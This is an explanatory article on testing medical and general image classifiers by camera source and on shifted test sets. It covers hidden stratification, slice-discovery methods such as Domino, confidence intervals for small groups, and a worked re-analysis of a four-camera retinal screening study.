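# Testing vision models by camera source and on ObjectNet-style test sets

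## What average accuracy hides, and two ways to look for it

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, such as "bicycle" for a street photograph or "diabetic retinopathy" (retinal damage caused by diabetes) for a photograph of the back of the eye. Developers usually summarize a classifier's performance by its aggregate accuracy, the share of correct answers over a whole test set. That number can be high even when the classifier fails on a large share of the pictures from one make of camera, or on everyday objects photographed from an unusual angle. Two kinds of evaluation look for such failures. One splits a test set into groups, for instance by the patients' sex or age or by the imaging device, and scores each group separately. The other uses pictures that were deliberately collected in a different way from the training pictures. ObjectNet, a crowdsourced set of photographs showing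 familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions, is an example of the second kind of test set.

### How a classifier is trained and tested

A classifier is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Training passes repeatedly through a large set of pictures labelled by people, adjusting the numbers to make the classifier's outputs match the labels more closely. The classifier can partly memorize these pictures, so its score on them overstates how well it will do on new ones. Developers therefore set some labelled pictures aside before training and test the classifier on those. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

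Testing a classifier works like an opinion poll, with the test pictures serving as a sample to estimate the error rate over all the pictures the same source could ever supply. The textbook chapter *Generalization* explains that the classifier is already fixed when it is tested, so testing it amounts to estimating a mean. With 10,000 test pictures, the estimate is accurate to within about one percentage point. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a contract that guarantees the classifier's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution, meaning pictures gathered from the same source by the same procedure. Such a test set is called an in-distribution test set. The guarantee does not cover pictures from any other source or, as is easier to overlook, any particular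 part of the same source.

Work on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dates from 2009 and that much of this field still builds on, showed how strictly one has to take "the same source". By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). But a model "trained on ImageNet" has normally been trained on a smaller benchmark from 2012 with 1,000 categories. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that more than 100 of these are breeds of dog. The benchmark's photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and crowd workers checked them against the labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives its size as over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Most papers report accuracy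 on the validation images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a second ImageNet test set that matched the first. They went back to Flickr, took pictures from a similar period, gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions and ended with 10,000 images. The classifiers of the time scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images; the best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The drop was too large to be chance, and the researchers attributed it to slightly harder pictures. A year later, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a statistical bias in how the replication had matched old and new pictures for quality. Correcting for it left about 3.6 of their initial 11.7-point drop unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from how the pictures were selected, even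 though the people selecting them had tried hard to hold the source fixed.

### The arithmetic of an average

Call a group of test images that share a recorded feature, such as the camera model, a stratum. If stratum *k* makes up a share $w_k$ of the test set and the classifier gets a share $a_k$ of its images right, the aggregate accuracy is the weighted sum

$$A = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_K a_K .$$

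Suppose that 95% of the images come from camera A and 5% from camera B, and that the classifier is right on 96% of camera A's images and 70% of camera B's. Overall accuracy is then $A = 0.95 \times 0.96 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.947$, or 94.7%. In a test set of 10,000 images, the classifier would make 380 errors on camera A and 150 on camera B, so camera B would account for more than a quarter of the errors with only 5% of the images. If accuracy on camera B fell from 70% to 50%, overall accuracy would drop by only one percentage point, to 93.7%.

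The weights describe only the test set. A clinic that owns only camera B will get 70% accuracy, whatever the published average, and a clinic with equal numbers of each camera will get 83%.

*Hidden stratification* is the usual name for unrecognized subsets of the data on which a model may behave differently. The term goes back to *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), which reports differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, typically ones that were rare, badly labelled or hard to tell apart by eye. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises testers to evaluate relevant subsets independently, including those defined by scanning equipment, because larger subsets can dominate any measure over the whole test set.

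### Measures other than accuracy

Accuracy has a second weakness that appears even within one stratum. A hypothetical screening test covers 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| System clears the patient | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, 810 of 900, or 90%. Accuracy is 890 of 1,000, or 89%. A system that cleared every patient would have a higher accuracy, 90%, but a sensitivity of zero.

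Real results can come close to this. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. Its accuracy was 0.87 and its specificity 0.94, but its sensitivity was 0.47, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. These figures imply that roughly 15% of the images were positive, so labeling every image negative would have given an accuracy of about 0.85.

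Most medical classifiers give each image a score, and the system reports a positive finding when the score exceeds an operating threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC (some papers write AUROC) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the images to which it assigns a 30% risk show the disease.

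Comparing cameras by AUC alone can hide a large drop in sensitivity. Suppose three diseased eyes score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, three healthy ones score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and the threshold is 0.50. The system classifies all six correctly. A second camera then takes darker pictures of the same eyes, and every score falls by 0.25. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUC is still 1, but only one diseased eye now scores above the threshold, and sensitivity has dropped to a third.

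Like overall accuracy, overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the cameras' values, but the weights are each camera's share of the diseased cases. For specificity, the weights are each camera's share of the healthy cases. The pooled AUC is not a weighted average of the cameras' AUCs, because it also compares diseased patients on one camera with healthy patients on another.

### What changes with the camera

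*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) divides the making of a digital image into four steps. Light arrives from the scene, the sensor turns it into an electrical signal, the camera processes that signal (noise reduction, white balance, colour grading), and then it writes out the final image. Each step affects the result. A higher ISO setting, which makes the sensor more sensitive, brightens the picture but can add noise. A slow shutter admits more light but blurs movement, and a wide aperture also admits more light but narrows the zone in focus. Automatic exposure is designed to choose settings that look good to people, and a classifier may do better with others.

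Optics and field of view vary a lot among cameras that photograph the retina. The five models in *Reliability of Using Retinal Vascular Fractal Dimension as a Biomarker* covered 40 or 45 degrees and produced images from 1024×1024 to 3744×3744 pixels. More pixels do not guarantee more detail. *Modern technologies for retinal scanning and imaging* gives the finest resolution of such cameras as about 6 micrometres, and only over a small field with the pupil dilated; at 50 degrees it is nearer 10. *Wide-field imaging with smartphone based fundus camera* compares a phone-based camera that captures 65 degrees in one shot with a laser scanner that covers 200 degrees and makes its colour images with one red and one green laser. Haemorrhages in the scanner's images appear in a different red and at a different scale than in the ordinary colour photographs a classifier may have been trained on.

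A camera's internal image processing can matter as much as its lens. In *ISP4ML* (2019), a classifier trained on images from one simulated sensor and tested on images from another lost 4.3 points of accuracy when each sensor had its own tuned processing, and about 22 points on raw sensor data. So good processing hides much of the difference between sensors. But it also introduces differences of its own, as *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) showed. Five phones on one mount photographed the same pictures on a screen in a darkened room. A single classifier was between 59% and 64% accurate on every phone, but for 14 to 17% of the pictures it was right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other. Saving the same raw photographs in four file formats produced such disagreements in 9.66% of cases, and converting them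 with two different image-processing programs did so in 14.11%. Near-equal accuracy on two devices therefore does not mean that the same images, or the same patients, get the right answer on both. A camera's model name is also an incomplete record, since a software update may change the processing but not the name.

### Stratified and shifted evaluation

The names for the two evaluations come from D'Amour and colleagues. In a stratified evaluation, the tester divides the standard test set by the values of a recorded feature and compares the same performance measure across the groups. In a shifted evaluation, the tester measures performance on a test set that differs from the training data in a known way. The tester can make such a set by altering existing images, for instance with artificial noise, by changing how people collect new ones, as with ObjectNet, or by changing the instrument.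 In their third type, the contrastive evaluation, the tester alters a single image in ways that should not matter, such as a slight change of brightness, and checks whether the output changes. This can expose a specific flaw in a model's behavior that an average over a whole test set would hide.

An evaluation by camera is stratified if it compares devices that all contributed training images, and shifted if it tests the model on a held-out device, one that contributed none. This distinction holds even if the results appear in adjacent rows of the same table.

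Studies that break down results by scanner disagree on whether the manufacturer matters. *A4-MR* (2026), on magnetic resonance scans, found no significant gap by sex, age or field strength, and named scanner vendor as the one consistent source of disparity. *Comp2Comp* (2026), which covers software for CT scans, found no large differences in sensitivity between manufacturers for its bone-density module. However, specificity was only 66.7% (with a wide interval, 49 to 81%) on scans with slices thicker than 3 mm, against 78.4% overall, so this scanner setting may have affected accuracy. A split by manufacturer can also show a gap without identifying its cause. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports 6% lower performance on images from Fujifilm machines than on those from the best manufacturer, and suggests that wrong tags in some of the image files are the likely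 cause.

A stratified evaluation can only compare groups that are present in the test set and recorded. *meval* (2025), which introduces a statistical toolbox for such comparisons, is therefore too hopeful when it claims that finely stratified analyses can answer whether a model works for every patient. Bissoto and colleagues had a data set with more than 80 recorded factors, and splitting by the usual ones gave sensitivities between 0.39 and 0.60. When they instead let an algorithm group the X-rays by similarity, the sensitivities of its 15 groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. Part of that spread comes from the grouping method, because the algorithm also used the classifier's predictions, and a group made up of positive predictions is bound to show high sensitivity and low specificity. Still, two of the groups had similar recorded characteristics but differed by 24 points in sensitivity, which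 the records did not explain.

Shifted evaluations are limited too, because they measure the effect of the shift that somebody chose to collect together with anything else that changed during collection. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark made by printing ImageNet photographs and photographing the prints under varying light and camera settings. They rebuilt the set-up in four versions that differed only in print size and lens zoom. With the same source pictures and automatic exposure, accuracy averaged over 12 model configurations was 28% on the original benchmark's images, 54% in their closest reconstruction and 88% with larger prints and a tighter zoom.

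The ranking of methods also changed. On the original images, a technique that chooses the exposure to suit the classifier scored 49%, against 28% for automatic exposure. In all four rebuilt versions, automatic exposure scored slightly higher. Yuan and colleagues used only 20 source pictures, so differences of about a point between the two methods mean little. The rise from 54% to 88% is much harder to attribute to chance, and it came from print size and zoom, which the benchmark was not designed to test.

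## Choosing the groups to compare

It is safer to write down the groups, and the measure for comparing them, before running the model on the test set. A tester who looks for weak groups after scoring the model will almost always find some, and can usually think of a reason why they matter.

### Defining the groups in advance

The groups to compare are based on what varies where the system will be used, not only the make of the camera. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, suggests grouping by grade, stage, treatment status, specimen type and scanner. Chest X-rays can also be grouped by beam direction. A back-to-front (PA) image is preferred for judging heart size because a front-to-back (AP) image magnifies the heart. Bissoto and colleagues tested a classifier for enlarged hearts and found a sensitivity of 0.59 on PA images and 0.46 on AP images.

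The next step is to find these features in the files. Medical images usually come in the DICOM format, whose header has fields for the manufacturer, model name, software version, device serial number, institution and settings such as slice thickness. Photographs often carry EXIF data, with the camera's make and model, exposure time, aperture and ISO value. Anonymizing software often deletes serial numbers and institution names, many websites strip EXIF data from uploads, and one manufacturer may appear under several spellings. A tag can also be wrong, as may have happened with the Fujifilm images mentioned earlier. When a test set is still being collected, it helps to decide which fields to keep before anonymizing it. Images with a missing value can form their own group, labelled "unknown". Dropping them would be risky, since an old machine that writes no software version may also take worse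 pictures.

Then comes the level of detail.

| Level | What it can reveal | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Broad differences in sensors and image processing | One bad model can disappear among several good ones |
| Model | Differences in optics, resolution and field of view | Every model needs enough diseased and healthy cases |
| Model and software version | A change in processing after an update | Few images per version, and the field is often empty |
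| Single machine or site | A faulty machine or a local habit | Machine, staff and patients are hard to tell apart |

Splitting a test set into finer groups quickly leaves few cases in each. A test set with 1,000 diseased cases spread evenly over four manufacturers has 250 per manufacturer. Splitting each manufacturer's cases evenly among three models leaves about 83 per model, and two software versions per model reduce that to about 42. With three age bands, each group has about 14 cases, so one missed case changes the sensitivity by about seven points, even before accounting for statistical uncertainty in such small groups. Comparing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester makes 24 independent comparisons between groups that do not really differ, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 71%.

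A workable rule is to use the finest level at which every group has some minimum number of diseased and healthy cases, and to merge smaller groups upward, from version to model and from model to manufacturer. Merging by case count, which the tester can do before seeing any predictions, avoids the bias introduced by merging after seeing the scores.

### Keeping each patient on one side of the split

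One patient often supplies several images, such as scans of both eyes, neighbouring slices of one scan, or X-rays from successive days. If a patient's images appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier can score well by recognizing the patient. *More slices, less truth* reports that, among magnetic resonance imaging studies, those that split images at random usually claim accuracies above 95%, while those that keep each patient's images in a single set report 60 to 90%. The studies cover different tasks, so the gap does not measure the effect of the overlap, but it is in the expected direction.

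Putting all of a patient's images in the same group prevents a model from being tested on patients it saw in training. Deleting duplicate files does not guarantee this. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* describes a data set from which the researchers had removed exact copies but which had no patient identifiers. The classifier made no errors on the internal test set, but without identifiers nobody could check whether it had seen the same patients in training.

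Patient overlap between the training and test sets can also distort a comparison between cameras. If the clinic with camera A sees its patients every month and the clinic with camera B sees them once, a random split by image gives camera A's test group many patients who are also in the training set, and camera B's none. When a device is held out for testing, a patient photographed on both the old and the new camera has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set. If a rare camera has too few test patients, the tester can assign more of its patients to the test set, but must then reweight the aggregate accuracy so that the camera does not count too heavily.

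### Why camera groups are not enough

If a classifier misses a disease equally often on every camera, comparing its results by camera will not reveal this failure, however finely the cameras are divided.

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. They asked each model 6,048 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular finding was present in a chest X-ray. The questions covered seven findings, two sexes and three age bands. Each combination had 72 images with the finding and 72 without, so each finding had 432 positive and 432 negative cases. Dividing images into such fine groups can leave too few in some of them. Kale and Bajwa had to drop pneumonia because there were only five positive images from men over 80, and they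 merged the two oldest age bands.

They then repeated the questions about pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) on a second data set, SIIM-ACR, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax by hand.

| Model | Accuracy, all findings | Sensitivity, pneumothorax | Sensitivity, pneumothorax, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 37.7% | 47.0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 67.1% | 86.1% |
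| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 0% | 0% |
| MedVLM-R1 | 50.2% | not analysed | 0% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces in the first set, and both wrote fluent explanations of why the lung looked normal. Full-resolution images did not help Qwen2.5-VL, and a version ten times larger found only 19. MedVLM-R1 answered "no" to nearly everything, so Kale and Bajwa left it out of the per-finding analysis.

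The paper's title fits these two models badly because their average scores were already poor. Half the questions had the answer "yes", so guessing gives 50%, and the two models scored 53.4% and 51.8%. MedGemma is the better case for splitting results by diagnosis. It had the highest accuracy of the five models, yet it missed 62% of the pneumothoraces and wrongly reported atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) on about 68% of the X-rays labelled as free of it. Lingshu was almost eight points less accurate overall but better at pneumothorax, with 77% accuracy on the balanced cases against MedGemma's 66%. A hospital choosing between them by average accuracy would therefore have picked the worse pneumothorax detector. All five models are small and open, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures are weak evidence about larger commercial systems.

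Groups can also combine several features. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that label faces by gender, and crossed race and age with lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. The worst group's accuracy was up to 26.43 points below overall accuracy. They counted only groups above a minimum size, which reduces the effect of chance, but the lowest of many scores is always partly due to chance.

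Groups also overlap, so a gap between two of them may be due to a third feature. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found that architectural distortion (breast tissue pulled out of its normal pattern) raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers allowed for breast density, race and age. Density and race had no significant link to misses, though a table that split the results only by race or only by density could have suggested one.

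For a medical system, the minimum is to report sensitivity and specificity for each diagnosis, both overall and within each camera group where there are enough cases.

### Groups that nobody labelled

All of this depends on someone having recorded the feature that matters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically relevant failures do not always match the metadata developers have. This problem is called hidden stratification. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described it in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* and tried three ways of finding the hidden groups.

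In the first method, schema completion, an expert lists the subtypes of a disease in advance and labels them in the test set. On pelvic X-rays, a model that found 98.1% of hip fractures overall found only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were 38 subtle fractures, so the second figure is rough. The method depends on the expert thinking of the right subtypes.

In the second, error auditing, a radiologist looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. The best-known case in the field came from such an audit, which found that many of the pneumothoraces missed by one chest X-ray model had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. After the radiologist labelled the drains, the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, against 0.87 overall. About 80% of the positive test cases had a drain. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, who are the ones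 in danger. However, an auditor can find only visible patterns and may miss rare ones.

The third way is to group the images with an algorithm. The researchers took the list of numbers the classifier computes for each image just before its answer, and used these lists to cluster similar images. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster. An auditor shown both clusters would probably have noticed the drains. The same method failed on X-rays of arms and legs, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

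### How Domino searches for weak groups

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, turned this idea into a three-step method. They call a group a slice.

The first step converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Domino takes the embedding from a separate network such as CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions and places matching text near the image.

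The second step sorts the images into groups. Each image $i$ has an embedding $z_i$, a true label $y_i$ and a prediction $\hat y_i$ from the classifier under test. Domino assumes that every group $S_j$ has a certain size, occupies a bell-shaped region of the embedding space, and has its own mix of true labels and of predictions. It then looks for the groups that make the data most probable, by maximizing

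$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

The algorithm alternates between assigning images to groups and re-estimating what each group looks like. Increasing the exponent $\gamma$ shifts the groups from images that look alike toward images with the same kind of error, such as diseased cases that the classifier labeled healthy.

The third step gives each group a description. Domino averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average embedding for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase from a long list whose embedding best matches the difference. For a group of false alarms from a bird detector, the phrase might be "sky".

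To test Domino, the researchers built 1,235 cases with a known weakness, using photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. In each case, one subgroup was rare in training, had many wrong labels, or broke a correlation that the classifier could exploit. Domino found the weak group in only 36% of the cases, though earlier methods found it in no more than 23%. The researchers warn that such a tool can create a false sense of security. On photographs where the weakness came from a correlation, sorting images by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's grouping. Sorting this way takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying first.

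Images from different cameras may be especially hard to separate by clustering. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks learn during training to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how the image was taken, so clustering their representations may miss those differences. Using an outside network like CLIP avoids part of this problem, but CLIP learns from captions, which seldom mention sensor noise or processing software, so its training does little to make it represent them.

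### Hidden groups in 22,281 chest X-rays

Bissoto and colleagues applied a simplified Domino to their enlarged-heart classifier, which they had trained on 178,684 images. For each of 22,263 validation images, they compressed the CLIP embedding and added the classifier's predicted probabilities. They then fitted 15 groups to these data. Unlike the original Domino, their version ignores the true labels, so it can also assign a new patient to a group before the diagnosis is known. They assigned the test images to the same 15 groups and compared the classifier's performance on each group with its performance on all the other images, correcting for the number of comparisons.

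In one trial, researchers added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to X-rays, with each artifact appearing on 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones. The method separated all four combinations, but the artifacts were deliberately conspicuous, so the trial shows only that the method can find strong effects.

On the unaltered X-rays, accuracy varied much more across the 15 discovered groups (0.61 to 0.92) than across the 17 groups based on recorded features (0.80 to 0.94). Sensitivity differed significantly from the rest in a similar number of groups, 7 of the 15 and 6 of the 17. The share of patients with an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across the discovered groups, and this difference by itself affects accuracy.

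To find out what the groups had in common, the researchers checked which recorded features were unusually frequent in each. Features of image acquisition had the strongest links to the groups, especially whether the view was frontal or lateral and whether it was PA or AP. One group consisted largely of men with a high body mass index, and the classifier detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in that group. Another contained many patients with pacemakers. Several had no clear explanation. The two similar-looking groups whose sensitivities differ by 24 points are weaker evidence than they seem, since one estimate has a margin of error of ±18 points and the pair was chosen after the results were known.

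The groups also depend on the network used to find them. Four of the 15 groups found with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text, had links to lung disease, compared with none of those found with ordinary CLIP. A discovered group is best treated as a lead for a radiologist to follow up.

### Confirming a discovered group on fresh data

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on every kind of image, and an algorithm randomly divides 1,500 images into 15 groups of 100. The worst group will score about 85% on average, just by chance. Measured again on new images, it will score about 90%. Real search methods can exaggerate the gap more than this because they look for groups where errors are concentrated. Searching for groups in which the usual ranking of models does not hold can exaggerate differences in the same way.

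To confirm a group, the tester freezes its definition and applies it to images not used in the search. Bissoto and colleagues searched on one set of images and measured on another, but both sets come from the same collection. They describe splitting it by image and don't mention keeping patients apart. New patients, preferably from another hospital, would be a harder test. It also helps to replace the cluster with a rule that people can check, such as "has a pacemaker", so that they can label and test the group anywhere without the original software.

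A group defined by the model's predictions can look weak because of how it was chosen, and testing on new data does not fix this. One of the 15 groups consisted of positive predictions, so its sensitivity of 0.98 and specificity of 0.02 will recur in every new sample. Its AUC of 0.67 is not independent proof of failure either, because cases with similar scores are harder to rank. Defining groups by the images or the patients, without using the predictions, avoids this problem.

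### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for separate tests by scanner and describes subset results as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* recommends routinely giving sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup, with confidence intervals.

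Official texts are less settled. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guidance on the evidence that manufacturers should submit for devices containing AI. In July 2026 the agency still marked it "Not for implementation". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency intends to publish "as resources permit" during the fiscal year, which ended on September 30. The draft was also late, since the agency had first planned it for fiscal 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Its recommendations are non-binding, but manufacturers can use them as a sign of what reviewers may want.

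In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, a category that could include vision-language models. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a two-stage proposal, with benchmarking followed by confirmation under clinical conditions.

In the European Union, manufacturers of medical devices must monitor safety and performance throughout a device's life and look for situations that put patients at increased risk. The AI Act adds duties on data, robustness and human oversight for high-risk medical AI, but these do not yet apply. Bissoto and colleagues argue that searching for hidden groups would help meet both sets of duties, though the provisions they cite are about risk and performance in general.

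*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, September 15, 2025) sets out the final minimum criteria for reporting such studies. Under the first item of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a study should report at least one measure of accuracy in its title or abstract. A single pooled figure satisfies that item, so readers looking for results by camera or site have to read further into the paper.

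Published subgroup results are still rare. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices in which fewer than 19% came with information on age subgroups and fewer than 4% with information on race or ethnicity.

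## Estimating performance per device from few images

Only people who have the disease count towards a device's sensitivity, so even a study of more than a thousand people can estimate it imprecisely. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested a phone-based retinal camera with built-in AI in a general outpatient department in Monrovia, Liberia. Of the 1,198 people in the accuracy analysis, only 11 had retinopathy serious enough for a referral. The system flagged 10 of them, a sensitivity of 90.9%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 58.7%. The interval for specificity, based on the 1,187 people without referable disease, was much narrower, from 99.1% to 99.9%.

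The researchers had planned for more cases. Estimating a sensitivity $S$ to within $\pm L$ takes about $n = 1.96^2\,S(1-S)/L^2$ diseased cases, which gives 139 for a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five points. They assumed one participant in ten would have retinopathy, so about 1,390 people would have been enough. But most people in a general outpatient department do not have diabetes, and the share with referable retinopathy was 0.9%. At that rate, finding 139 cases would take about 15,000 people.

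### Intervals for small numbers

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion such as sensitivity, a good default is the Wilson interval. If the system is right on $x$ of $n$ cases, with $p = x/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

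For sensitivity, $n$ is the number of diseased cases photographed on that device, so adding healthy patients does not narrow the interval. An observed sensitivity of 90% has an interval of 70 to 97% with 20 diseased cases, 79 to 96% with 50, and 85 to 93% with 200.

The simpler textbook formula, the Wald interval, is $p \pm z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. When a system makes no errors, $p(1-p)$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The percentile bootstrap has the same problem. It draws new samples from the observed cases, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the results, but resampling 36 correct answers always gives 36 correct answers.

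André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared such methods on 12 medical classification tasks with 19 models each. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's real outputs, treated it as the truth, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. With 10 cases, the Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time and the percentile bootstrap interval 91%. They found the difference mattered only below about 25 cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports worse results for the bootstrap, whose intervals rarely reached 95% coverage when the true proportion was 0.95. Good screening systems often have a sensitivity around that level, so the Wilson interval is the safer choice for them.

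When a model makes no errors, mental arithmetic is enough to estimate an upper limit on its miss rate. If the true miss rate is $q$, the chance of no misses in $n$ diseased cases is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $q \approx 3/n$. A model with no misses in 36 diseased eyes photographed with one camera could therefore still have a miss rate of about 8% on that camera. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% takes 60 diseased eyes without a miss.

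### Four retinal cameras

*Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Aduriz-Lorenzo, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2026) compares the grades of an AI system called DRISTi with those of one ophthalmologist on 760 retinal photographs, 187 to 192 from each of four types of camera. The main target was more-than-mild retinopathy, meaning moderate or worse disease or signs of swelling at the centre of the retina. The researchers concluded that performance was "robust and consistent" across the cameras.

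The study's table by camera gives percentages without counts, but we can work them out. For example, the Canon sensitivity of 93.62% has to be 44 of 47, because no other fraction of a plausible size rounds to it. The whole study had 161 diseased and 578 healthy gradable images. Subtracting the other cameras' counts leaves 36 and 146 for the Crystal Vue camera, which has 100% sensitivity and specificity. The recovered counts add up to the published totals except for one false alarm (40 instead of 41). The intervals below are Wilson intervals, whereas the original table gives "100–100" for both Crystal Vue measures.

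| Camera | Diseased eyes flagged | 95% interval | Healthy eyes cleared | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canon CR2/CR2 AF | 44 of 47 (93.6%) | 82.8–97.8% | 119 of 137 (86.9%) | 80.2–91.5% |
| Crystal Vue NFC 600/700 | 36 of 36 (100%) | 90.4–100% | 146 of 146 (100%) | 97.4–100% |
| Topcon NWC 400 | 41 of 44 (93.2%) | 81.8–97.7% | 125 of 145 (86.2%) | 79.7–90.9% |
| Zeiss VISUCAM 500 | 32 of 34 (94.1%) | 80.9–98.4% | 148 of 150 (98.7%) | 95.3–99.6% |

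"Healthy" here includes mild retinopathy.

The specificities differ between cameras. If all four cameras shared the overall false-alarm rate of 6.9%, each would have produced about 10 false alarms, but they produced 18, 0, 20 and 2. A chi-squared test, which sums the squared differences between observed and expected counts after dividing each by the expected count, gives 37.0 with three degrees of freedom. If the cameras had the same specificity, a value at least that large would occur about once in 20 million tries.

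That figure assumes independent images, but the data set had no patient information, so some patients may have supplied several. If every patient supplied two images and the system was always right on both or wrong on both, the test value would fall to 18.5, for a p-value of about 0.0003, and the conclusion would not change. At these rates, screening 1,000 healthy eyes would lead to about 138 unnecessary referrals with the Topcon camera and 13 with the Zeiss. The cameras may not have caused this difference, since 23 of the 41 false alarms in the text were eyes with mild retinopathy, which may have been more common on some cameras than on others.

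Sensitivity is harder to judge. The system missed eight diseased eyes in total, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.5, which is no sign of a difference but no good evidence of equality either. Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals for Crystal Vue and Canon, gives an interval for the difference in sensitivity that runs from 4 points in Canon's favour to 17 points in Crystal Vue's. To claim that two cameras perform alike, a tester has to set the largest acceptable gap beforehand, say five points, and show that the whole interval lies within it.

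The claim of consistency is best supported for specificity on a narrower target, vision-threatening retinopathy. Specificity was between 98.1% and 100% on every camera, with six false alarms in all, and chance easily explains the spread.

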